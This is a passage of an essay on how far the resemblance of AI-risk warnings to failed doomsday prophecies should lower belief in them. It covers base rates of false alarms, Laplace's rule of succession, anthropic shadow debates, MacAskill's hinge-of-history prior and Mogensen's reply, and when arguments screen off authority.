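The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies such as fluoridated water, DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he examined whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false alarms at the start. He considered who first raised each alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it, and he identified features that help to distinguish the two. If he is right, a person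 who looks only at the base rate ignores useful information, even within a fairly narrow class of warnings.

In most of the case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the warnings were sound and nobody acted on them. The cases include lead in petrol, mercury and second-hand smoke. However, the agency chose cases for their lessons, so they aren't a representative sample of warnings. It also acknowledged that the lack of analysis of false alarms was a gap in its first report, published in 2001. The reports show that ignoring a warning can do great harm, but they can't show what share of warnings deserve attention.

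Researchers have also searched the science policy literature for warnings that somebody had called false alarms and interviewed authorities on regulation, which gave them 88 cases. After detailed examination, they accepted only four as cases of needless regulation. Among the rest, some risks were real, some were still in dispute, and some had never led to regulation. Critics of AI warnings should therefore be careful about citing stock examples of panics. But because this search began with alleged false alarms, it too cannot show how common false alarms are among warnings in general.

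Most of these warnings concerned health or the environment, not the whole future of humanity. In *Memetic Judo #1*, a reply to people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, Will Petillo tallied predictions closer to that scale. He left out religious predictions and counted only dooms that a large share of the relevant experts had taken seriously. He could think of four. He judged the Malthusian crisis, in which population outgrows the food supply, to be false. He considered the ozone hole a true threat that was averted, and nuclear war another, at least so far. He thought climate change was probably true if nobody had done anything.

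Petillo says he was working from memory and that his scoring is subjective. His verdict on the ozone layer is easy to defend, since scientists measured the damage and governments then restricted the chemicals responsible. Nuclear war is much harder to score, because treaties and caution may have prevented it, or it may never have been as likely as people feared. Any list of this kind is hard to score when it includes disasters that people may have averted. A warning that something will happen unless people act has not failed if they acted and it did not happen. But if a defender of such warnings assumes that every disaster that never came was prevented, no warning can ever turn out false.

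Warnings of mass death have a mixed record. Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation failed badly. But the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS each killed tens of millions of people, and many had expected the war. A critic who says that doom never arrives can therefore only mean human extinction.

The economist Robin Hanson also took an outside view, but reached almost the opposite conclusion from taw. He looked at how fast the dominant form of life or economy had grown over the very long run, and found a few sudden jumps in the growth rate. As Yudkowsky reports his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Human hunters, who appeared about two million years ago, doubled in number every 230,000 years, and farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy at first doubled every 58 years, and now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated that the economy would double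 every week or two in the next mode of growth.

The figure depends on how one extrapolates. Growth became roughly 150 times faster with the first jump, 270 times with the second and, if we use the current doubling time, 57 times with the third. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives doubling times from about three weeks to about three months, and even a three-month doubling time would transform the world.

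Hanson's class contains events, though, not predictions like taw's. Nobody is known to have predicted farming, so we can't use the jumps to estimate how often people who predict a jump are right. They do show that rare changes in the world's growth rate have happened, which refutes the claim that they never do. Hanson also denied that he meant this one projection to settle the argument. He thought of inside and outside views as the ends of a scale, and wanted people to compare the track records of the concepts they relied on, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

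### What a hundred failures imply

Suppose a critic settles on a class and finds 100 predictions in it, all of them false. The chance that the next one will come true is still above zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out a rule for cases like this:

chance of success next time = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

With no successes in 100 trials, the chance is 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. A single success would raise it to about 2 per cent. In the comments under the original post, taw agreed that past failures make the chance low but not zero.

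The rule follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, that the results are independent given that chance, and that every value of the chance from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the first trial. Each failure then makes the high values seem less likely and the low ones more likely.

The most problematic assumption here is that the trials are alike. Suppose 95 of the 100 predictions came from religious visions and five from engineers worried about something they were building. If we treat them all alike, the next engineer has a 1 per cent chance of being right. If we count only the engineers, the rule gives about 14 per cent. The visions may also be less independent than they look. If they all derive from ten old books, we have something closer to ten trials than to 95, and the rule gives a chance of about 8 per cent after ten failures.

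Most of the 14 per cent comes from the second assumption, so it is hardly a finding about engineers. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 50 per cent, which is an absurd starting probability for the end of the world, and five failures are too few to lower it very far. So the critic must choose between a large class that differs from the new case in ways that may matter and a similar class that is too small to support much of a conclusion.

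### What survivors can never record

*Memetic Judo #1* argues for discounting the record of failed predictions because people can only ever look back on a history in which humanity survived. Whether the past danger was tiny or enormous, they would never find a fulfilled prediction of human extinction.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) worked out how large the resulting error might be. To illustrate their example, imagine 200 planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of a giant volcanic eruption that its people would survive only one time in ten. About 100 planets have an eruption. People survive on about ten of these and on all of the other 100. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only ten have had an eruption. Going by history, the inhabitants would put the chance at 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, underestimating it by a factor of 5.5.

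This factor grows as the eruptions get deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the three authors concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Max Tegmark and Bostrom had reasoned similarly in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), after people worried that a particle collider in New York State might destroy the planet. They argued that the Earth's long survival can't reassure us, because all observers will find that their own species has survived so far. They proposed avoiding this bias by estimating the danger from the dates when habitable planets formed.

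Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He says that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it makes no difference in itself that we could not easily have had other evidence. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, you should be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to zero. He thinks we should reason the same way about a long history without fatal eruptions.

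Much of the contrary view's appeal comes from a comparison with fishing. If a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she learns nothing from her catch about smaller fish. Thomas then supposes she knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is now good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so her inability to catch one can't be what makes her catch uninformative in the first case.

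Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it answers the wrong question. Somebody who already knew that the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2 should expect fewer past eruptions than that chance implies, given that people are still around. But we know the history and want to find the chance, so we should also count our survival as evidence about that chance.

Suppose that people have lived through twenty periods, each with the same chance of an eruption, and that nine eruptions in ten are fatal. If the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, they had about a 1 in 156,000 chance of surviving all twenty periods. If it was 1 in 11, they had an 18 per cent chance. Their survival is therefore very strong evidence for the lower figure. Thomas shows that, in a long enough history, this effect exactly offsets the one Ćirković and colleagues noticed, so the frequency people observe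 is a good guide to the true chance.

He also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where no eruption can harm her. Unlike Jack, her contemporary on Earth, she would have been around to see a fatal eruption if one had happened. But they know the same facts about the Earth's history. The main difference is that each knows which of the two they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

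In a comment on the paper under Rose's (2024) post, also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell compared extinction with rain. If you think the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 per cent or zero, surviving a year should lower your credence in the higher risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. Given the same probabilities, a dry day should lower your credence that you live in a rainy place by the same amount.

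Lukas Finnveden found a small difference between two ways of reasoning about one's place among observers when there are several inhabited planets. In his example, the credence in the higher risk is 38.5 per cent under one and 35.7 per cent under the other. Trammell traced the difference to the doomsday argument, on which being early in history is evidence that few people will ever live. Both came to think that a real anthropic shadow, in which survivors' records understate the risk of catastrophe, would require a peculiar class of observers, such as people alive at one particular stage of a young civilisation. Neither knew of anyone who had defended such a class. Scott Alexander thought the shadow might still exist under assumptions about as weird as those in other puzzles of this kind. The answer can therefore depend on which class of observers one counts oneself among.

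Thomas has the stronger case, and it supports the critics of prophecy. Suppose each date that a prophet named for the end had carried a real 10 per cent chance of it. Humanity would then have had about one chance in 38,000 of surviving 100 such dates. Since it did survive them, the prophets were almost certainly not detecting any real danger. This holds even though nobody could have recorded a correct prediction.

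Survival is much weaker evidence about a new danger. Thomas discusses a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the age of our species, about 200,000 years, to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the risk is one in 100 million per year than if it is one in 14,000. But machines more intelligent than people did not exist during that time, so our survival is not evidence about how dangerous they would be.

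### Disasters that leave witnesses

Wars, famines and epidemics leave survivors who can say whether anyone predicted them, and smaller asteroid impacts leave craters. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that geologists can partly make up for missing evidence of the largest impacts by extrapolating from smaller ones and comparing the results with other bodies in the solar system. Critics can fairly count Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine against him, because many people would have survived the famine to confirm it.

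The same goes for value lock-in. People would still be alive afterwards, and their historians could record that nothing important had changed for thousands of years. No historian has yet been able to write that. Li Si's Qin dynasty did not last, and the Nazis' promised thousand-year Reich ended after twelve years. These failures are evidence that it is very hard to fix a society's values permanently, and no selection effect explains them away. How much we can infer from them about AI depends on whether AI could remove the usual causes of such regimes' collapse, including defeat in war, revolt and the death of the ruler.

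## How far should the resemblance lower credence?

MacAskill's case against the idea that we live at the hinge of history starts from the number of people across history, not from failed prophecies. He asks how likely it is, before looking at the evidence, that the people alive today are the ones who matter most. He thinks this is so unlikely that anyone who becomes convinced of it has probably made a mistake.

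### A random person from all of history

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. Influence depends on what people know, whereas the decisive-era claim is about how pivotal a time is. His argument applies to both, because it would apply to any property.

The argument relies on a rule that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, before considering anything else you know about yourself, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who ever live. If there are *n* people, your chance of being among the *m* with the most of some property is *m*/*n*. For example, a person in Scotland who has never told a joke should put their chance of being one of the hundred funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million.

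The prior becomes extremely small when the population includes future people. If people settled 0.1 per cent of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each as live on Earth, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them would be one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in a hundred million.

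In his earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William MacAskill counted centuries instead. The last stars will form in about a trillion years, and a 0.01 per cent chance that civilisation survives until then gives an expected million centuries. Centuries near the end have little future left to influence, so he counted only the first tenth, which gave a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential. He called the argument very rough.

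Toby Ord suggested setting the prior differently, with a standard statistical rule called the Jeffreys prior. MacAskill objects that Ord's method would have made it very probable that the most influential people were in the past, and that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". He accepts that earlier people have more of the future to affect, but this makes less difference than one might expect, because the first person who ever lived had only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle.

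### Unlikely or fishy?

A low prior settles little by itself, because people constantly learn things that were very improbable beforehand. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them all face up, you can be sure of their order because you can see them, even though the chance of getting that exact order was about 1 in 10⁶⁸.

Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, each suit running from two to ace. If you shuffled the pack well, this order was exactly as improbable as any other. But if nobody shuffled it, perfect order is fairly likely. Even if you had put the chance of an unshuffled pack at one in a million, you should now be practically certain that nobody shuffled it. MacAskill calls a conclusion like "I shuffled these cards and they came out in order" fishy, meaning that it is improbable and that another explanation, not itself wildly improbable, would make the evidence unsurprising.

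*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* argues that the belief that we live at the hinge of history is fishy because poor reasoning could so easily produce it, for example through salience or confirmation bias. Concluding that this is the 1,047th most influential century would not raise the same worry. That is just as improbable, but no familiar bias would lead anybody to believe it. The article concludes that the evidence for the hinge is "almost certainly a false positive", like the positive results that occur when many healthy people are tested for a rare disease.

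MacAskill also points out that raising a credence from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of more than 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments about AI were informal and were not based on data or a well-understood mechanism, so he saw no reason to give them millions of times the weight of a good trial.

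This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because glancing at the cards on the table gives a Bayes factor far above 10 million. A glance is such strong evidence because people hardly ever see a particular order of cards that isn't there. Likewise, the strength of the evidence about AI depends on how often people would have similar evidence in an era that was not decisive.

### How often does an ordinary century look decisive?

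*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* contains a calculation of this. Suppose people at the hinge of history would certainly have evidence that seemed to show they were there, and people in 1 per cent of ordinary centuries would have evidence that seemed just as good. The Bayes factor is then 100. If one century in 100,000 is the hinge, that century looks decisive, and so do about 1,000 others. Somebody who knows only that their own century looks decisive therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living at the hinge.

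If only 0.01 per cent of ordinary centuries looked decisive, there would be about ten false candidates instead of 1,000, and the chance that a century that looks decisive really is decisive would be 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. That is high for a claim about the whole future of humanity. Both sides can accept the prior and the arithmetic and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about what share of ordinary centuries look decisive.

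MacAskill got his 1 per cent by supposing that people in just one of the past hundred centuries would have had evidence that seemed strong. He considered this generous to the claim. He lists times that might have seemed decisive, including those of Moses, the Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If we count the colonial period as one century, that makes about eight centuries. At 8 per cent, the chance that a decisive-looking century is the real one falls to about 1 in 8,000.

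But most people in those centuries never asked whether they lived at the most influential time in history, so MacAskill is guessing what they would have answered. John Adams, the second US president, came closest to asking. He wrote that the institutions Americans were creating would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they began wrong, only an accident could put them right. He may yet prove correct. MacAskill includes the founding of the United States among the times that may really have been unusually influential, along with the Second World War and the period when the major religions formed. Some of these eras can therefore be false positives only for the claim to be the most influential ever, because people who thought that a great deal depended on what happened then were right.

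The lower figure of 0.01 per cent is harder to justify from history. It means one century in 10,000, or once in a million years, which is about five times as long as our species has existed. Even if nobody in the past hundred centuries had evidence like today's, Laplace's rule would give about a 1 per cent chance that someone in the next ordinary century would have it. So a defender of a much lower figure has to argue from the details. For instance, nobody during the Reformation could point to a machine that was taking over the work of thinking, or explain how the outcome would be protected from every later change.

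Deciding how similar the evidence has to be is another form of choosing a reference class. Specific accounts of how one invention could determine the future are much rarer than the common feeling that these are momentous times, but they can still be bad arguments.

MacAskill did not settle on 1 in 1,000 either, and in 2019 put his own credence between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a range he described as "very made-up and very unstable". He raised it because the present is unusual in ways that nobody disputes. All of humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group could affect everyone, and the world economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. MacAskill calculates that if it grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy.

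He considers this the strongest argument on the other side. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of exceptional growth should give at least 10 per cent to its falling within the present 10,000 years or so. He objects that this doesn't single out our century from the others in that period. But dividing the 10 per cent equally among a hundred centuries still gives each of them 1 chance in 1,000, a hundred times the original prior. From that prior, a Bayes factor of 100 raises the credence to about 9 per cent, even if 1 per cent of ordinary centuries look decisive. The evidence about AI must then add something beyond the economic growth already counted in the prior.

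### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, identifies a deeper problem with the prior, which is that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that a vast number of people will exist. If that version is true, humanity is not about to die out, and nobody needs to hurry to prevent extinction. Parfit meant almost the opposite, since he thought humanity's survival was in doubt.

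The obvious repair is to say that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance that there will be very few, but the prior is then no longer as low as before. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. On MacAskill's reasoning, our chance of being among the million most influential seems to be 1/E(N), where E(N) is the average of N over all the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Mogensen shows that the self-sampling assumption gives a different answer.

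His example is a party. If there are 20 guests, your prior that you are the one the host most admires should be 1 in 20. Suppose, to take the example further, that you don't know the size of the party, and that it is equally likely to have 2 guests or 200. The expected number is 101, but your chance is not 1 in 101. If the party is small, you have a 50 per cent chance of being the favourite, and if it is large, you have a 0.5 per cent chance. The average of these is about 25 per cent. In general, one works out the chance for each possible size and then averages the chances:

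chance of being in the top million = sum over every *n* of [probability that N = *n*] × 1/*n* = E(1/N)

E(1/N) can be far greater than 1/E(N), because small populations contribute most to E(1/N) and large ones contribute most to E(N). Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last, in which case N is 7,700. This possibility alone adds 10 per cent of 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to E(1/N). The prior is therefore at least ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

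MacAskill might recover a low prior by including the dead. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior that we are among the million most influential people up to now is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that this is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to spend money now or leave it to later generations, because nobody can leave money to the past. But the decisive-era claim is not about charitable giving, so this reply does less to defend it. Including the dead in Mogensen's example changes the 1 in 77,000 to about 1 in a million, which is still a trillion times MacAskill's figure.

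Mogensen's other answer is that MacAskill himself thinks we have more influence than any earlier generation. MacAskill notes that an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw turned into mice, and would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. By the same reasoning, we should expect people after us to know more than we do and have even more influence. Mogensen replies that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as spending resources directly and what counts as investing them, although MacAskill's result depends on the difference. Early generations shape what later ones know and want, which would normally count as influence. In any case, this argument is about who is best placed to do good, and even ignorant people can settle the future by accident.

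### What remains of the suspicion

An example counted in centuries shows how much Mogensen's reply achieves. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that it is the first of a million. The average of the chances, E(1/N), is just over 10 per cent, while 1/E(N) is about 1 in 900,000. But nearly all of the 10 per cent comes from the short future, in which this century is the most influential of those remaining only because there are no others. If there are a million centuries, the prior that this one is the most influential is still one in a million.

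So the reply helps warnings of extinction a lot, but it doesn't help the claim that humanity will survive and that somebody alive this century will fix its values for the next million. MacAskill had anticipated something like this in a March 2020 correction to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, where he explained that 1/*n* was the prior if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. He proposed discussing the combined claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead.

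The self-sampling assumption doesn't supply the 10 per cent chance of extinction either. Anyone who accepts that figure, and also thinks humanity will probably last a million more centuries, must already believe that this century is unusually dangerous. If every century carried the same 10 per cent risk, humanity would be very unlikely to survive even a hundred of them. The belief that this century is more dangerous has to come from evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI.

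MacAskill's suspicion of faulty reasoning is therefore still justified, but it is no longer overwhelming. With a prior of one in a million trillion, nearly everyone who reached the conclusion would be mistaken, even if people wrongly reached it only one time in a billion. With a prior of 1 per cent, credence depends heavily on how reliably people reason. It rises to 50 per cent if 1 per cent of ordinary eras produce equally convincing evidence, but only to 9 per cent if 10 per cent of them do. A critic then has to show that people who find such evidence convincing are often wrong, and can't just point to the size of the universe.

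### Counting the same likeness twice

A defender who starts at 10 per cent because of the dangers from AI cannot then raise that figure by pointing to the same dangers. Critics make the same mistake in the other direction. Suppose someone gives the decisive-era claim a prior of 1 per cent because claims that everything is about to change forever rarely come true. This prior already reflects the claim's apocalyptic content. Lowering it again because the claim sounds apocalyptic would count the same evidence twice, like starting with the rate of lung cancer among smokers and then raising it because the patient smokes.

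Only a further feature, such as a bad method, can lower the 1 per cent. Suppose the claim's defenders ignore all evidence against it, as do the defenders of 20 per cent of true claims of this kind and 60 per cent of false ones. The Bayes factor is one third, so the odds on the claim fall from 1:99 to 1:297, a probability of 0.34 per cent. If the critic counts the same feature again, the odds fall to 1:891 and the probability to 0.11 per cent. The second reduction is a mistake, because once we know that the defenders ignore evidence, being told so again is no more likely if the claim is false than if it is true.

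The repetition is easy to miss when the wording changes. A critic may call the defenders dogmatic, then say that nothing could refute them, and then compare them to a sect that kept changing the date of the Last Judgment. If all three remarks describe the same refusal to accept evidence, they count once. If they overlap only partly, each counts for what it adds. Suppose the defenders also call their critics wicked. Among claims whose defenders ignore evidence, perhaps this happens with 50 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. It would then lower the credence only from 0.34 per cent to 0.28 per cent.

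It is also possible to count the same historical failures twice. Someone who finds a hundred failed predictions of a new age, and concludes that the next has a 1 per cent chance of being right, has estimated how often such predictions come true, which already allows for false positives. Lowering that estimate because so many past centuries seemed decisive would count those failures again. MacAskill's calculation avoids this because his prior comes from the number of centuries and he uses the historical record only for the rate of false positives.

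One commenter in an online discussion of a popular attack on fears of superintelligence shared those fears but accepted that their resemblance to promises of immortality and predictions of apocalypse was evidence against them. The commenter thought this resemblance justified lowering one's credence only once, whereas repeating an experiment can increase one's confidence each time. The commenter also wanted defenders to actually lower their credence and to say openly that they had.

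The woman with the positive test result would learn something new from a second, independent test, but not from rereading the first result. Similarly, a reader learns very little from a tenth critic who has noticed the same likeness as the other nine. A single reduction can still be large. A Bayes factor of one third would lower someone's credence from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, though few people would ignore an 8 per cent chance of extinction.

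### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill has since moved a long way towards the view he criticised. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. People would then face a rapid series of what the paper calls "forks in the road of human progress", which are hard-to-reverse decisions about matters such as new weapons, concentrations of power and the rights of digital beings.

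*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues largely from growth rates. It says that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but that the amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. Once AI does about as much thinking as people, the total should therefore grow far faster than it ever has. This extrapolation from trends is one of the kinds of evidence MacAskill had said was generally missing.

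He explained his change of mind in an interview about the paper for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation he had co-founded. Since about 2017 he had been informally comparing the outside view with the inside view, which starts from how things work. He thought a certain group who used the inside view had repeatedly been right. In early 2020 they took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously, and they also made good predictions about the date of the vaccine, solar power and AI progress. Some had bet their own money and earned far higher returns than the market.

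This is a reason, though not a very strong one, to think that careful inside-view reasoning produces fewer false positives than he had supposed in his earlier calculation. He regretted not having kept a formal record, and people remember successes more easily than failures. The successes were also forecasts about the next few years, which anyone could soon check, and being right about them does not show that somebody can tell what will last for a million years. MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

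His other reasons concern AI itself. By 2025, models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development. Investment was also growing so fast that AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, a change that can happen only once. He expected this to make the next five to ten years unusual for progress towards AGI compared with any other decade. This partly answers his own earlier objection that rapid growth could not distinguish this century from the following ones. He now thinks the evidence is better and that people like him are better at judging it, but none of his reasons depends on a different prior.

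*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which he wrote for Forethought, where he now works, addresses whether the effects would last. History has been full of upheaval, but he thinks it could settle, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then comes to rest in one slot. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction would come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as rulers using AI to keep their institutions in force indefinitely.

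A fall of a third could mean that there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, or that it is sure to settle some things and leave the rest open. Only the first reading fits the decisive-era claim well. On either reading, he now expects far more to depend on this century than he did in 2019, although the estimate is not directly comparable with the 0.1 to 1 per cent chance he gave then of this being the most influential time. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi write that people now alive may well see moments of lock-in, and name the development of AGI as a key one.

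MacAskill is still considering the practical question behind his original argument, whether to spend money now or later. In 2020 he considered investing it for 200 years, which at a 5 per cent return would multiply it about 17,000 times. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by him and Mia Taylor, compares how much good people could do if AGI comes soon with how much they could do if it comes later. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), the two discussed saving some money to buy the labour of AI systems once an intelligence explosion is under way. That may not be a long wait for someone who takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

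## When does the content of an argument make its resemblance irrelevant?

MacAskill changed his mind mostly because of facts about AI, such as how quickly investment in it was growing. Readers can look into these facts without knowing who MacAskill is or whether the people who agree with him behave like a sect. Under certain conditions, readers who have the argument can ignore everything about the people who make it. We can state those conditions using probability theory.

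### The sprinkler and the night

One fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question you are trying to answer. Yudkowsky explains this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with a garden sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time. The pavement becomes slippery a minute after the sprinkler starts and stays slippery until just after it stops. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90 per cent. The sprinkler is on for 10 per cent of the night, so if you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 per cent. If you know both, the chance is still 90 per cent, because night matters only by making it possible that the sprinkler is on, and you already know that it is.

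To work this out, you need to know how the facts are connected as well as the 90 and the 9. Here, night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, uses Reichenbach's formal definition of screening off. A fact C screens off B from A if B alone makes A more likely, but P(A | B and C) = P(A | C), where P(A | C) means the probability of A given C. In his example, a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. If detectives already know the suspect was there when the crime happened, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

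### From truth to argument to belief

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener sensibly gives the geologist's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the boy's 10 per cent. Both then present equally good, full technical arguments, and the listener checks the references. The geologist's claim is now at most slightly more credible than the boy's.

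Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who come across these arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, and their existence is evidence that the claim is true. But the truth influences the expert only through the arguments. Suppose 80 per cent of experts who read a particular argument accept its conclusion, and that they respond only to what is on the page. They are then as likely to accept it if the conclusion is false as if it is true:

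P(believer | argument, true) = P(believer | argument, false)

So for someone who already has the argument, the Bayes factor of the expert's belief is 1, and learning about it leaves the odds unchanged:

P(truth | argument, believer) = P(truth | argument)

The same reasoning applies to unflattering facts about believers. If odd robes are a reason for doubt only because people who wear them tend to argue badly, a reader who knows how good the argument is can ignore the robes. The record of similar claims still matters, because it can supply the prior. When an argument raises the odds of a claim tenfold, the final odds still depend on the starting odds. The record becomes irrelevant only when the argument is strong enough to settle the question from almost any starting odds.

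### What the reader has to know

This assumes that the reader has the whole argument. Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that this is rare outside a few technical fields, and that the arguments people present are often "only a small fraction of what convinced someone". An engineer may publish three pages about a danger but worry mainly because of what she has seen in twenty years at work. Her worry is then evidence of something that isn't in the three pages. The unstated reasons can also be bad ones, such as having seen a frightening film. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was surely right, but that people usually trust authority too much when they can partly judge the arguments themselves. He added that experts follow the herd too, and that mathematical errors go unnoticed.

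The reader also has to be able to judge each step. Yudkowsky said that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to anyone who can't, and that whether they sound convincing depends largely on who is making them. On global warming, he said, people would do even worse checking the evidence themselves than deciding whom to trust. Another commenter pointed out that one flaw can ruin an argument, and that someone who evaluates only part of it may miss the flaw.

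The last condition is that nobody picked the argument out of many because it was persuasive. Suppose a reader has a 10 per cent chance of being taken in by any one unsound argument. If somebody tries ten on her, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and with 100 it is practically certain. If that person then publishes only the one that worked, similar readers will probably fall for it too. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people repeat the arguments they found convincing, whether alarming or reassuring, and forget the rest. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski raised a similar suspicion when he asked whether superintelligence was "just a memetic hazard", an idea that spreads because clever people find it compelling.

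Yudkowsky concedes that authority always carries some weight, even when a reader comes close to meeting these conditions. A good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and may judge a difficult step using intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a well-known book on the subject, than if it came from himself. But he once found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case the algebra mattered more than Jaynes's experience.

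### How thorough does the check have to be?

Screening off therefore comes in degrees. To see how much resemblance matters after a check, suppose that sound arguments always pass and that the reader catches unsound ones with probability *d*. Let *s* be the share of arguments of this kind that are sound. Then:

chance that an argument that passes is sound = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

If 1 per cent of 1,000 arguments that resemble old prophecies are sound, a reader who accepts every sound argument and rejects 90 per cent of the unsound ones will accept 10 sound arguments and 99 unsound ones. An argument this reader accepts therefore has only a 9 per cent chance of being sound. In a more respectable class, where 20 per cent are sound, the same reader accepts 200 sound arguments and 80 unsound ones, and the chance is 71 per cent. For a reader who misses only one unsound argument in 1,000,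 the chances are about 91 per cent and more than 99 per cent, so the resemblance matters much less.

| Sound arguments in the class | After a check with *d* = 0.9 | After a check with *d* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 71 per cent | 99.6 per cent |

Before any check, the two classes are 19 percentage points apart. The weaker check widens the gap to 62 points, and the stronger one narrows it to less than 9. So a reader who has checked an argument fairly well may have more reason to care what it resembles than one who hasn't checked it at all. Resemblance becomes mostly irrelevant only when the check is so good that almost every argument that passes is sound.

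An argument that fails the check is unsound whichever class it comes from, so its resemblance to prophecy adds nothing to the case against it. Its conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

Cegłowski's robed visitors, who convince him in an hour that a UFO is coming, are an extreme case. Suppose that one such story in a million is true, and that an hour's conversation would expose 99 per cent of the false ones. Even after being convinced, he should give the story only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. He is right to distrust an argument he can't refute, because an hour is much too short to check such an improbable claim.

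Few checks are as good as the stronger one in the table. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. This shows that experts at two of the best journals regularly miss errors, but it doesn't measure *d*, because it leaves out the papers the journals rejected, and a flawed statistic need not ruin a paper's conclusion. Three independent readers who each caught 90 per cent of unsound arguments would together miss only one in 1,000. If they all tended to miss the same ones, the second and third readers would add very little.

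### Graves's reply to Cegłowski

Matthew Graves relied on this principle in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which answered Cegłowski's talk, including its list of likenesses to religion. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded.) Graves agreed that looking crankish counts against an idea. But suppose one apparent crank has good arguments for expecting AGI within a hundred years, and another has none for expecting UFOs to land in Greenland. Graves wrote that once he had heard the arguments, he would not need to "put much weight" on how the first person had looked.

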